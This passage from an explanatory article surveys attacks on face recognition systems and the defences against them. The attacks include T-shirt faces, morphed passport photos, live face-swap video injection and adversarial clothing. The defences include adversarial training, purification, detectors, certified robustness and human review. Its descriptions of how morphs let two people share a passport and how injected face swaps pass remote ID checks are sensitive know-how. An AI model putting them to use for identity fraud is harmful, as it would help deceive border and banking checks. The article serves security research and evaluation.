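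An officer would also see at once that the matching face was on a shirt. This advantage comes from seeing the whole scene rather than from seeing the face as a whole. Most face recognition software discards this context when it crops the image. Ibsen, Ide and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems*, showed that a simple rule can restore some of it. The rule compares the height of the lowest face in the picture with the top of the person's body, and it separated all the T-shirt images from 152 genuine ones.

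### Photographs blended from two people

Context is less helpful when the picture is in a genuine passport. A face morph is a photograph blended from two or more faces. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025), a guide for NIST, explains how two people could use one to share a passport. One of them applies with the morph in a country that lets applicants supply their own photographs, and the authority issues a genuine passport whose picture resembles both. At a border, an officer may then judge that the picture matches either person, and software may calculate a similarity high enough to accept either.

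The embeddings show why this works. Let *a* and *b* be the embeddings of the two people's photographs, and let *p* be the embedding of a new photograph of the first person. Suppose that blending the pictures produces an embedding *m* halfway between *a* and *b*, and that all the embeddings have the same length. Then

$$\cos(p,m)=\frac{\cos(p,a)+\cos(p,b)}{\sqrt{2+2\cos(a,b)}}$$

In the earlier example, two photographs of one person score 0.60 and photographs of strangers score 0.05. With those scores, the morph scores 0.45 against either person, so both people would pass a threshold of 0.30, even though the picture contains no hidden pattern.

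Better recognition doesn't solve the problem. If a better network raised the score for the same person to 0.80 and left the score for strangers unchanged, the morph would score 0.59. To exclude it, the operator would have to raise the threshold well above the level needed to exclude strangers, and some poor photographs of genuine travellers would then fail. This fits results that Mei Ngan of NIST presented in 2026. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*, leading developers' algorithms miss far fewer genuine matches than they did seven years ago, but their vulnerability to morphs has improved little, if at all. NIST's *FATE MORPH* benchmark measures vulnerability strictly, counting a morph as successful only if both people match it at a threshold that one in 10,000 comparisons between strangers would pass.

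People also have difficulty detecting morphs. Ngan and Grother point out that viewers readily recognise a morph of two people they know but take a morph of two strangers for another stranger. Officials nearly always deal with strangers. An alert official would usually notice a blend of a man and a woman, but a blend of two people of the same sex and race and a similar age is much harder to detect. Morphing software may leave traces around the irises, nostrils or lips, or remove a mole that one of the people has, but forgers can retouch such traces or hide them by printing and scanning the picture.

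Holistic perception offers no obvious protection against morphs, because even mismatched halves of two different faces look like one new face when joined. NIST's benchmark tests software, so it can't show whether officers miss more morphs than machines do.

How well software detects morphs depends partly on whether it has one photograph or two. A passport office may have only the suspicious photograph. NIST reports that detectors working from a single photograph can catch up to 100 per cent of morphs, with false alarms on 1 per cent of genuine photographs, if they were trained on examples from the same morphing software. If the morphing software is unfamiliar, the detection rate can fall well below 40 per cent. A border gate can also take a new picture of the traveller and compare the two, which gives a more consistent detection rate of 72 to 90 per cent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's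 *NIST Unveils Guidelines to Help Spot Face Morphing Attempts*.

In 2026, Ngan gave the example of a leading detector of this second type, which caught roughly 72 per cent of morphs with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. If 100 of a million travellers carried a morphed photograph, the detector would catch about 72 of them but also flag about 10,000 honest travellers, so fewer than 1 in 100 alarms would be correct. Ngan suggests running such detectors in the background at first and investigating the flagged cases later.

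The number 100 in this example is invented, because nobody knows how common morphs are. Ngan and Grother say that traditional border and immigration checks exposed the known cases. Those cases show that people have tried to use morphs, but not how many others got through.

### Swapped faces and injected video

Many companies now verify customers remotely by asking them to look into their phone or computer camera. An attacker can use face-swap software to put someone else's face on his own while keeping his pose, expression and lighting. He can then feed the result to the company through a virtual camera, a program that replaces the real camera's video. Specialists call this an injection attack. Because the swap is live, he can blink, speak and turn his head when asked, and so may pass checks meant to catch photographs and recordings.

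Biometric Update's *Biometric defenses put to the test with faster AI face-swap model* describes a fraud that combined a face-swap attack with a stolen identity. It got past checks of motor-vehicle records and an identity document, and ended with the transfer of a property valued at $75,000. The article cites no court or police record of the case. It also reports an estimate by the company Proof that a convincing live swap takes about 15 minutes to set up on an ordinary laptop and costs about 30 cents a minute to run.

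The figures for the spread of these attacks also come from companies that sell protection against them. Sumsub reports that sophisticated identity fraud grew by 180 per cent in a year, and iProov reports that face-swap attacks rose by 300 per cent. Without the starting numbers, neither figure shows how common the attacks are. Group-IB counted about 33 attempted injection attacks a day against one financial institution, or some 12,000 a year. This count includes only detected attempts and doesn't show how many succeeded.

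Injection also makes optimised attacks easier, because the pattern no longer has to survive printing or changes in lighting, although video compression might still damage it. In principle, an attacker could inject the faintly altered images that work so well in laboratories. But someone who wants to impersonate another person can already use a face swap, which gives the software a face it should recognise.

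### Clothing sold as protection

Optimised patterns have reached the public mainly as clothing. In July 2026, Digital Trends' *Anti-surveillance clothing is getting cheaper, but don’t expect an invisibility cloak* listed prices from 35 euros for a T-shirt by Urban Privacy to 620 euros for a hoodie by the Italian label Cap_able. Urban Privacy's shirts have fake faces scattered across them. Cap_able knits patterns created with AI and says versions of YOLO, an object-detection program, have mistaken its designs for animals or small figures.

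Cap_able's claim, even if true, is about detecting people, not recognising faces. Software that fails to detect the wearer's body might still detect and recognise his face. Printed faces may not hide him either. In the T-shirt study by Ibsen and colleagues, all three detectors found the wearer's real face in every image where he stood normally with his face uncovered, despite the large face on his chest. Software that compares every face it finds would therefore still compare his.

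Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review* is a rare independent test of products on sale. Its reviewer walked in front of a home security camera that sends an alert when it detects a person. She triggered no alert while wearing any of the four products from one brand or any of the garments from another. But the garments did not work against a second program, which detects people by their body pose. Glasses designed to block or reflect infrared light did not prevent the camera's alert, but they stopped her iPhone from recognising her. The review doesn't compare them with ordinary sunglasses, so it isn't clear how much their design mattered. One person's test of a few devices is not enough to predict what a police system would do.

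Sellers of adversarial clothing claim much more. Adversarial Apparel advertises T-shirts that disrupt face recognition, body mapping and object detection together. Biometric Update's *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion* reports that when Cap_able claimed its clothes made wearers invisible to face recognition, the developer NtechLab replied that its software works anyway. Both companies have an equal commercial interest in the answer.

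Covering the right part of the face may work better than any of these patterns. Petrelli and colleagues asked six product designers how they would avoid recognition, without telling them how the software works, and the researchers tried 50 of the ideas on themselves. Every disguise that worked hid the eyes and the bridge of the nose. Masks that left them visible failed, and so did most make-up. This fits with the eyes and eyebrows being important to Zhang and colleagues' face network.

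In the main experiment, 39 volunteers walked towards a camera placed like one at an access gate. Petrelli and colleagues divided them into three groups by skin colour, tested 54 configurations of open-source software, and reported the most accurate configuration for each group and disguise. Accuracy was 88 to 100 per cent without a disguise, 40 to 44 per cent with safety goggles, and 18 to 33 per cent with a tube of thin fabric printed with lines and pulled over the face. A real operator has to choose one configuration in advance and would probably do worse. The researchers avoided commercial software to protect the volunteers' privacy, so a better system might have recognised more of them.

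### Artificially aged faces

Researchers at the security company Kaspersky used generative AI to make people in portraits look older or younger. They say that many of the results looked like entirely different people, yet open-source software matched the altered portrait to the original in all ten cases.

The report in Curierul Național, a Romanian newspaper, is weak evidence. It gives no measurements of how people judged the pictures, or of how often the software, with the same settings, matched portraits of different people. A very low match threshold would also have produced ten matches out of ten. Even if the ten cases were a random sample, the result would be compatible with a true match rate as low as about 74 per cent.

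The newspaper repeats the conclusion that face recognition relies on deep geometric and structural features that survive such changes. That is possible, but AI ageing starts from the original photograph and may leave much of it intact, including details that real ageing would change. It is also unclear whether the software should match the two pictures, because a generated picture of someone at 70 is not a photograph of that person. If nobody thinks it looks like them, the match could be an error caused by software that is insensitive to differences people can see.

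## Tests of defences for face recognition

Developers can retrain a network to resist attacks, clean or screen its input images, or add checks outside the network, such as a depth camera or a human reviewer. Retraining is the most useful of these for understanding why networks are vulnerable, because it changes which features they use.

### Training on attacked images

In adversarial training, developers attack the network while it is learning and teach it to give the right answer anyway. For a face network *F* with weights ω, the goal is

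$$\min_{\omega,W}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} L\big(F_\omega(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i,\,W\big)$$

The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the most harmful change δ within the budget for each training image. The developer then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those altered images, which is the outer minimum. *W* contains the stored direction for each identity. If training works, the embedding of an altered photograph stays close to the embeddings of the same person's other photographs.

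Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so developers approximate the solution with a few steps of projected gradient descent. Each step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training with a nine-step attack takes roughly ten times as much computation as ordinary training.

Developers can also train on similarities directly. Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *StyleAT*, use an attacked photograph *a*, another photograph *p* of the same person, and a photograph *n* of whichever stranger in the batch looks most similar to the network. The loss is

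$$\max\big(0,\ \cos(F(n),F(a))-\cos(F(p),F(a))+\mu\big)$$

For example, let the margin μ be 0.20. Before the attack, the photograph scores 0.60 against the same person and 0.20 against the stranger, so the loss is zero. If the attack lowers the first score to 0.25, the loss rises to 0.15, which training can then reduce.

In *RobFR*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020) compared several defences on pairs of photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild. For each pair, they searched for the smallest change that fooled the network, then reported the median size. The table shows their results for dodging. One test capped the change to every pixel value, while the other capped only the average (root-mean-square) change, so the attacker could concentrate it where it did most damage.

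| Defence | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Change needed, every value capped (levels) | Change needed, free to concentrate (levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (network with the ArcFace loss) | 99.7 | 1.72 | 0.81 |
| JPEG compression | 99.6 | 2.77 | 0.75 |
| Coarser pixel values | 99.6 | 2.00 | 0.78 |
| Random resizing and padding | 99.4 | 4.56 | 1.86 |
| Standard adversarial training | 91.3 | 10.34 | 2.06 |
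| TRADES | 91.0 | 10.59 | 2.38 |
| Adversarial training with the ArcFace loss | 87.7 | 9.89 | 1.86 |

With standard adversarial training, an attacker had to change each value about six times as much to fool the network. But the network misjudged 8.7 per cent of ordinary pairs, compared with 0.3 per cent for the undefended network. TRADES, which *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) calls a benchmark algorithm, uses separate losses for ordinary and attacked images, with a weight to balance them. In the face test, it gave almost the same result as standard adversarial training.

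Yang and colleagues trained these networks against changes of up to 8 levels in every pixel value. When the attacker could instead concentrate the change in some pixels, adversarial training raised the amount of change needed to fool the networks by a factor of only about 2.5. The protection was therefore strongest against the kind of change used in training.

### Training against patches

Printed glasses concentrate an attack's changes in one part of the image. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, simulated such glasses on pictures of ten people, with frames covering 6.5 per cent of the image. Ordinary adversarial training worked well against faint changes. When every pixel value could change by up to 4 levels, one adversarially trained network was still right 89 per cent of the time, compared with less than 2 per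 cent for an undefended one. Against the glasses, even the best version of this training left accuracy below 40 per cent, and it reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures to below 70 per cent.

Wu and colleagues therefore trained networks on a different attack. A program slides a grey rectangle, about a tenth of the image in size, over the face to find where it most disrupts recognition, then fills the rectangle with an adversarial pattern. The network learns to name the person despite the rectangle. In some of their examples, the rectangle landed on the eyes or upper lip, which also made the face harder for people to recognise.

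This training worked far better against the glasses. Wu and colleagues also tested it against square patches of various sizes, placed at random. The table gives the percentage of pictures that each network classified correctly:

| Training | No patch | 5% of image | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.3 | 80.7 | 41.2 | 19.4 | 9.8 | 5.8 |
| Against faint changes | 94.2 | 48.3 | 34.4 | 28.9 | 23.5 | 19.0 |
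| Against wide rectangles | 99.3 | 98.7 | 97.8 | 97.2 | 81.2 | 24.2 |
| Against squares | 99.4 | 98.4 | 97.3 | 96.5 | 63.2 | 44.1 |

Training against faint changes made the network more vulnerable to the smallest patches than it was with no defence. Training against rectangles did not reduce its accuracy on unaltered images, possibly because a patch leaves 90 per cent of the image untouched. The network can keep using faint features there, whereas a change spread over the whole image makes all of them unreliable. Telling ten people apart is also an easy task, so a system that has to recognise more people might lose some accuracy.

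The protection held against attacks slightly larger than the rectangles used in training, but collapsed against larger ones. *FACESEC*, co-written by Tong and Vorobeychik, reports that rectangle training similarly failed to protect networks against a grid of coloured squares on a fabric mask, which covers much more of the face than the training rectangles did. *FACESEC* also found that systems that compare the faces of people absent from the training photographs, as most real systems do, were more vulnerable than classifiers with a fixed list of names.

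### Altered age and pose

Shapira and colleagues altered faces by adjusting the settings of an image generator, rather than by adding faint pixel patterns or changing a small region. The adjustments mainly changed the apparent age, pose and lighting. The researchers limited how much the settings could change, not the pixels. They then trained networks on weaker versions of the same attack and tested the networks on 216 pairs of photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, with a threshold that accepted 1 per cent of strangers as matches.

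At a moderate attack strength, an undefended ResNet matched 70.8 per cent of the pairs. Rectangle training did not help, giving 69.4 per cent, while the new training gave 84.3 per cent. At the highest strength, the figures fell to 39.5, 35.4 and 50.7 per cent, respectively. People also had much more trouble matching the most strongly altered faces, so some of the networks' errors at that strength may occur because the pictures really do seem to show someone else.

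The new training also helped against DiffPrivate, an attack that uses a different type of generator and was not included in the training. At the attack's highest strength, the match rate rose from 33.8 to 47.2 per cent. The network did not become less accurate on unaltered pairs; its accuracy went from 99.1 to 99.5 per cent, a difference of a single pair. Training each network took about four days on eight graphics processors. Shapira and colleagues believe this is the first defence designed for such general changes to a face, but it still fails in about half of the hardest cases.

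### Cleaning the image first

A developer who doesn't want to retrain the network can try to remove the attacker's change from the image. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and rounding pixel values to fewer levels erases small differences. DiffPure, a purification method, adds random noise to drown out the attacker's pattern, then uses a diffusion model to turn the noisy image back into a clean one. The pattern survives if there is too little noise, but too much noise also erases details that identify the person, and the diffusion model then fills in plausible facial detail that may not match that person's face.

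Shapira and colleagues tested cleaning methods against an attacker who knew the network but not the defence. DiffPure raised the share of correct matches by up to 36.6 percentage points against DiffPrivate, but lowered it by up to 6.0 points against their own attack. Simpler filters raised it by up to 31.5 points against DiffPrivate and by at most 6.0 against their own attack. This is probably because DiffPrivate adds faint pixel noise along with its visible changes, which cleaning can remove, whereas their own attack ages the face without adding noise, so the result already looks like a clean photograph.

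Purification can also damage genuine photographs. Kilany and Mahfouz describe systems that purify only the images a detector flags, so that fewer genuine users fail to match. These systems depend on the detector as well as the purifier.

### Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. If a purifier *P* cleans the image before the network *F* compares it with the reference *r*, the attacker can compute the change for the whole system:

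$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(F(P(x+\delta)),F(r)\big)\big]$$

The average is over any random choices that *P* makes, so randomness alone doesn't stop the attack. Shapira and colleagues didn't test the purifier and filters against an attack of this kind. They did test their own training method against one, and it made a large difference. At DiffPrivate's highest strength, one of their retrained networks matched 88.9 per cent of pairs when the attacker had prepared the images using the undefended version, but only 50.0 per cent when the attacker had used the retrained network itself.

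A defence can also make the attacker's calculation fail without making the network more robust. Suppose it rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16. Changing a value from 102 to 103 has no effect, because both become 96, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show the attacker how to change the pixel. But changing it from 103 to 105 changes the rounded value from 96 to 112. This is called a masked gradient, because the defence hides the weakness from the attack without removing it. An attacker can get around it by computing the gradient as if there were no rounding, then checking the result on the real system.

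*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) found that seven of nine recently published defences relied on this effect. Its adapted attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. Yang and colleagues' results for JPEG compression are similar. With a simple gradient attack that could concentrate its change, JPEG seemed to raise the amount of change needed from 0.86 to 1.36 levels. With the stronger attack in the table, the amount was 0.75, no better than without a defence.

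A defence can look much stronger when it is tested with fewer attack steps. Wu and colleagues attacked one adversarially trained face network with changes of up to 16 levels. The network was right on 31.5 per cent of pictures after seven steps, but on only 9.6 per cent after 20.

AutoAttack became a standard test because it leaves researchers less room to choose a weak attack. It combines four attacks (Croce and Hein, 2020). Two are versions of projected gradient descent that set their own step sizes, and a third looks for the smallest change that fools the network. The fourth changes random squares of the image and keeps the changes that help. It doesn't use gradients, so gradient masking can't stop it. A network counts as robust on an image only if all four attacks fail. When Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published models, all but one did worse than their developers had reported.

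AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks, so it can miss a weakness that an attack designed for a particular defence would find. It was also made for classifiers and for pixel changes of limited size. Researchers have to adapt it for face matching, and it doesn't cover attacks that use glasses or masks.

Results on small photographs of objects show that adversarial attacks remain difficult to defend against. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports that a new form of adversarial training gave 82.6 per cent accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, 56.3 per cent after 20 steps of projected gradient descent and 51.0 per cent under AutoAttack. Using stronger attacks during training doesn't easily solve the problem. In the same paper's tables, this lowered a rival method's accuracy on ordinary pictures from 82.1 to 77.6 per cent and raised its accuracy under AutoAttack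 only from 50.7 to 50.9 per cent.

### Detecting altered images

A detector tries to recognise that someone has altered an image, usually with a second network trained on genuine and attacked examples. The face detectors that Kilany and Mahfouz list mostly faced a few standard attacks. An adaptive attacker can add the detector's score *D* to the quantity he is minimising:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \cos\big(F(x+\delta),F(r)\big)+\lambda D(x+\delta)$$

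The weight λ sets how much the attacker cares about staying undetected. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods in 2017 by adapting their attacks. A detector may still be useful if it forces the attacker to make a more visible change, as happened with Sharif and colleagues' generated eyeglass frames.

Shapira and colleagues point out that a detector can flag an image but doesn't identify the person in it. This may not matter at a locked door, where the system can refuse entry and call a guard. It matters a great deal in a police search, because a person whose flagged image is discarded has avoided recognition. Many flagged images will also be harmless, since people use beauty filters on their own photographs.

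Because attacks are rare, most of a detector's alarms would be false, as in the example of morphs at a border. As an illustration, suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of genuine attempts, and that one attempt in 10,000 is an attack. For every 10,000 attempts, the expected numbers are

$$\text{attacks caught}=1\times0.95=0.95\qquad\text{false alarms}=9{,}999\times0.01\approx100$$

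The operator would face about 105 false alarms for each attack caught. To reduce this to one, the detector could wrongly flag only about one genuine attempt in 10,500. Applying a second detector with the same error rates to the flagged images would leave about 1.1 false alarms per attack caught and still catch 90 per cent of attacks. This assumes that the two detectors' errors are independent, but a blurred or heavily filtered photograph could easily mislead both.

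### Guaranteed robustness

No test can rule out a better attack, so some researchers try to prove that none exists within a certain limit. In randomised smoothing, the system makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, and gives the answer that the network chooses most often. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and let *p* be the probability that the network gives this answer for a noisy copy. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved that, if *p* is above one half, no change to the image with a Euclidean length below

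$$R=\sigma\,z(p)$$

can alter the result, where *z* converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, as it did in the formula for *d′*. For face matching, the two possible answers are "match" and "no match" with a fixed reference photograph. In practice the system estimates *p* from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than complete certainty.

Printed glasses can change an image by much more than the guaranteed radius, *R*. Wu and colleagues used images with 150,528 values and, in their strongest version, noise with σ = 1 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. If the network gives the same answer for 99 per cent of the noisy copies, *R* is 2.33. This allows a typical change of about 1.5 levels on the scale from 0 to 255 if the change is spread over the whole image, or about 6 levels if it is confined to the 9,784 values inside the frames.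 Printed glasses can easily change those values by 64 levels, which gives a length of about 25, more than ten times the guaranteed radius.

The test results fit this calculation. After changes of length 3, the smoothed network was still right on 83.0 per cent of pictures, compared with 3.2 per cent for an undefended one. With the glasses, accuracy was below 20 per cent even for fairly weak attacks. Attackers who work only with image files can also exceed the limit. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) reports that a query-based attack on robust face networks succeeded with changes averaging up to 9 in length, well above the usual bounds.

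Other methods give guarantees against small patches of any colour or pattern. In Levine and Feizi (2020), the network classifies the image many times, using only one narrow strip each time. Each answer counts as a vote, and the most common answer wins. Suppose a face crop is 112 pixels wide and the strips are vertical and 20 pixels wide, with one starting at each pixel column and wrapping around at the edge. A patch 16 pixels wide can touch at most 16 + 20 − 1 = 35 strips. In the worst case it moves 35 votes from the winner to the runner-up, so it cannot change the result if the winner leads by more than 70. If all 112 votes go to these two identities, the winner needs at least 92 votes to 20.

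Glasses 80 pixels wide would touch 99 vertical strips, and no lead in the vote is large enough to make up for that. Horizontal strips would work better, since glasses 25 pixels high would touch only 44, but the winner would still need at least 101 of the 112 votes. The model would have to identify the person from nearly every strip alone, including those that show only the forehead or chin.

This kind of guarantee depends on processing the face in separate pieces, much as BagNet does with objects. If a change in one strip could affect how the network represented the others, there would be no guaranteed limit on the number of votes a patch could change. The clearest guarantee against patches therefore comes from making a network less holistic, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that holistic processing protects against attacks.

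### Checks outside the network

Presentation attack detection looks for signs that the camera is filming an artefact instead of an uncovered live face. It may analyse skin texture or movement, or use additional sensors. A depth camera can tell that a photograph or phone screen is flat. An infrared camera can often detect a screen, because most screens give off little infrared light. Other checks deal with different attacks:

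| Measure | What it can stop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Texture and movement checks | Printed photographs, replayed video | Glasses or make-up on a live face |
| Depth camera | Flat pictures and screens | Three-dimensional masks, face paint |
| Infrared camera | Most screens, some prints | Patterns on a live face |
| Comparing the positions of face and body | Faces printed on T-shirts | Pictures held at head height |
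| Proof that video came from the real camera | Injected face swaps and altered files | Anything in front of the camera |
| New photograph at the border | Some morphs in passports | Morphs that closely resemble the traveller |

Attacks that use glasses or make-up are hard to detect because the face underneath is real, with the right depth and natural movement. If the system also uses depth or infrared images to recognise the person, a pattern that works only in visible light should have less influence. Kilany and Mahfouz cite evidence that such systems can still fail when an attack targets only one sensor. They also describe an attack that gets past liveness checks by projecting changing patterns of light onto a live face.

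Tests of these measures often cover only one artefact. Biometric Update's *T-Shirts have become a facial recognition threat* says that operators can combine the T-shirt rule of Ibsen and colleagues with other presentation attack detection. The rule made no errors, but the test included only 152 genuine pictures, so the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2 per cent. At a busy gate, that would mean many false alarms.

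A depth camera might detect a phone held in front of the mouth as a flat object covering part of the face. Leonenkova and colleagues often fooled a commercial camera by holding up a phone in this way. They describe defences against physical attacks as limited, but they did not test manufacturers' proprietary defences.

### Using several networks

An operator can also run each face through two or more networks, hoping that an attack on one will fail on the others. The benefit depends on how the system combines their results. Suppose a pattern lets its wearer dodge one network half the time and another 10 per cent of the time, independently. If a match from either network is enough, the wearer escapes recognition in 5 per cent of attempts. If both must match, the wearer escapes in 55 per cent. Requiring both makes impersonation harder, so a phone should do that, while a watchlist, which people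 try to dodge, should accept a match from either.

In practice the errors are not independent. Shapira and colleagues found that DiffPrivate images made to fool convolutional networks had little effect on a vision transformer, which still matched 90 to 97 per cent of the pairs. An attack aimed at the transformer reduced this to 49 per cent. Adding a transformer would therefore help against an attacker who didn't know about it. It would help much less against the researchers' other attack, whose success on a new network was usually within 5 to 15 percentage points of its success on the original one.

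Simple patterns can also affect several networks at once. In digital tests by Borsukiewicz and colleagues, a chevron pattern computed on FaceNet reduced the accuracy of FaceNet to 0.6 per cent, of TransFace, a transformer, to 36.4 per cent, and of IResNet50 to 57.9 per cent. An attacker who knows or guesses which networks are combined can compute one pattern against all of them.

### Human review

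Faint pixel changes are least likely to mislead a human reviewer, as they barely affected people in the experiments described earlier. If such a change makes software reject a genuine match, the faces should look unchanged to someone who compares the two photographs. A reviewer watching the camera can also notice a printed face on a shirt or a phone in front of someone's mouth.

A human reviewer can only judge the photographs that the software returns. In a database search, a successful dodge pushes the person's own photograph off the list of candidates, so the reviewer sees only strangers and can't find the match by looking more carefully. Reviewers can also reject a correct match that does appear. Human review is therefore a better safeguard against impersonation than against dodging.

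To detect impersonation, the reviewer must judge whether two photographs of unfamiliar people match, which is difficult even for professionals. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, asked Australian passport officers to compare people standing in front of them with photographs. The officers accepted 14 per cent of the photographs that showed someone else. They did no better than students, and experienced officers were no more accurate than new ones, although some individuals did very well. An attacker can also choose a target who looks like him, and the strangers that software finds in a large database are likely to look alike, so the pairs the reviewer sees are harder than random ones.

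If officers with this error rate reviewed every alarm from the detector in the illustration, the detector and officers together would stop about 82 per cent of attacks (0.95 × 0.86). The true figure could be lower, because the officers in the experiment saw impostors often, whereas a reviewer would see one attack among roughly 100 genuine users and might come to expect every alarm to be false. Morphs would be even harder to detect. The forensic specialists in the study by Hahn and colleagues were more accurate, but they knew they were choosing between two people, and few operators could afford for such specialists to examine every alarm.

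## Studies of whether human-like models are harder to fool

If networks are easy to fool because they process images differently from people, making them more human-like should make them more robust. Researchers have tested this mainly on object-recognition networks, for which many standard comparisons with people exist. They have also studied whether robust networks are more human-like. Neither property guarantees the other. No attack could change the answer of a network that gave every picture the same label, but such a network would be nothing like a person. A network could also agree with people about every ordinary photograph and still be fooled by small changes to the pixels.

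### A comparison of 118 models

Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, compared 118 object-recognition models on 106 benchmarks from the public Brain-Score collection. The neural benchmarks measure how well a model's activations match recordings from the visual areas of primate brains. The behavioural benchmarks compare the model's answers with people's, and the engineering benchmarks measure performance on difficult images, such as distorted ones. The researchers then attacked each model with AutoAttack, changing each pixel value by at most 0.25, 0.5 or 1 on the scale from 0 to 255.

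Average benchmark scores were weak predictors of accuracy under attack:

| Average score | Most variance explained (%) | Budgets with a significant relation |
|---|---|---|
| Neural | 13 | All three |
| Behavioural | 7.1 | Quarter level only |
| Engineering | 27 | Quarter and half level |

Even the neural figure corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.36. In the best case, performance on difficult pictures predicted robustness better than resemblance to brains or to human answers did. On many individual behavioural benchmarks, models that agreed more with people tended to be easier to fool at the two larger budgets.

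Hoak and colleagues used smaller changes than the limit of 4 levels that developers usually set when testing robust ImageNet models. At 4 levels, most ordinary models would fail on nearly every picture, which would hide the differences between them. The results may therefore be better evidence of why some fragile models are less fragile than others than of what would make a model robust.

Averages may also hide important differences, because a model can be more human-like in some conditions than in others. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, sorted distorted pictures by how much the distortion reduced people's accuracy, then compared the mistakes that people and models made. Models trained on images and text resembled people most consistently. Whether convolutional networks or vision transformers came closer depended on how difficult the pictures were, but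 the paper's abstract and introduction contradict each other about which type did better on which pictures. People's mistakes were more similar to each other's than to any model's.

### What the shape benchmarks measure

Hoak and colleagues found stronger correlations with a few individual benchmarks. Three of these use pictures like the cat with an elephant's skin, and a model scores higher when it classifies them by shape. The correlations with these three therefore mean that models which classified by shape more often were harder to fool. Two others compare a model's activations with the responses of brain cells to textured pictures. A high score on these means that the model predicts the cells' responses well, whether or not it prefers texture. Hoak and colleagues describe the benchmarks in different places as measuring selectivity for texture, selectivity for texture or shape, and a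 preference for texture over shape. The last description is incorrect and would imply that models which rely on texture are harder to fool.

These correlations don't show that shape bias made the models robust. Adversarial training raises both robustness and shape bias, so any adversarially trained models among the 118 would produce a correlation even if shape bias had no effect on robustness. The strongest correlations are also probably somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers picked them out of 318 (106 benchmarks at three budgets). Even if no benchmark were related to robustness, about 16 of the 318 correlations would be significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

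A better test is to raise a network's shape bias directly and then attack it. Training on repainted photographs raises shape bias, and Geirhos and colleagues found that it also made networks more robust to distortions such as noise and low contrast. That result does not cover strong attacks, so it leaves open whether raising shape bias protects against them.

The Configural Shape Score comes closer to measuring holistic processing than shape bias does, because it requires a model to recognise two objects made from the same pieces. Doshi and colleagues found that it correlated strongly with robustness to five kinds of noise (0.81, compared with 0.62 for shape bias). They did not report how the high-scoring models fared under adversarial attack. Adversarial training barely changed the score, so an object network can evidently become more robust to attack without becoming more sensitive to how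 parts are arranged. Their results don't show whether greater sensitivity to arrangement would also make a network more robust to attack.

### Do robust networks agree with people?

Some evidence suggests that adversarial training makes networks more human-like, at least up to a point. Perturbations made from robust networks sway people far more than those made from ordinary ones. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) also cites an earlier experiment with small, simple images designed so that a robust network and an ordinary one would label them differently. People tended to choose the robust network's label.

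Reznik and colleagues instead made robust networks disagree with one another. They used four classifiers trained against changes of up to 4 levels. For each image, they picked two classifiers and two categories, such as lion and race car. A search then adjusted the settings of an image generator to make the following product as large as possible:

$$f_1(\text{lion}\mid x)\times f_2(\text{race car}\mid x)$$

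Here *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the probabilities that the two classifiers assign to the categories. The product approaches 1 only if the first classifier is confident that image *x* shows a lion and the second is confident that it shows a race car. Because the images came from a generator trained on photographs, they all contained something that looked like an object, although some were hard to describe.

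The researchers made 1,008 such controversial stimuli from six pairs of classifiers and eight categories. Sixty people judged them, ten per image, choosing between the two categories with no time limit. The table shows how often each classifier matched people's choices on the images made to target it:

| Classifier | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | Agreement with people (%) |
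|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0 | 42.2 | 51.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7 | 49.7 | 48.6 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8 | 60.1 | 50.8 |
| Swin-L | 79.7 | 62.3 | 49.3 |

The two classifiers in each pair always disagree about these images, so every human answer matches exactly one of them. Their average agreement with people therefore has to be 50 per cent, however human-like they are, and the four figures in the last column do average 50.0. This average is not evidence that the classifiers are unlike people, even though the majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer about 86 per cent of the time.

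The four classifiers' scores had to average 50 per cent, but each could score higher or lower. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one classifier's predictions, that classifier agreed with them 85.5 to 87.9 per cent of the time, so the other three must have averaged about 38 per cent. The results with real people therefore show that none of the four was much closer to people than the rest, but they can't show how close the four are as a group. Two classifiers that agreed with people about nearly every possible image would still average 50 per cent if researchers tested them only on images on which the two disagreed.

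The stronger evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers, which the researchers had not used to make or choose the images. On average, these agreed with individual participants 67.3 per cent of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3 per cent of the time. Random answers would agree half the time, so the classifiers reached about 55 per cent of the above-chance agreement that people reached. Individual classifiers' agreement with people ranged from 60.7 to 73.2 per cent. The classifiers agreed with one another 67.2 per cent of the time, no more than they agreed with people, so they don't seem to share a single machine-like way of dividing up these images.

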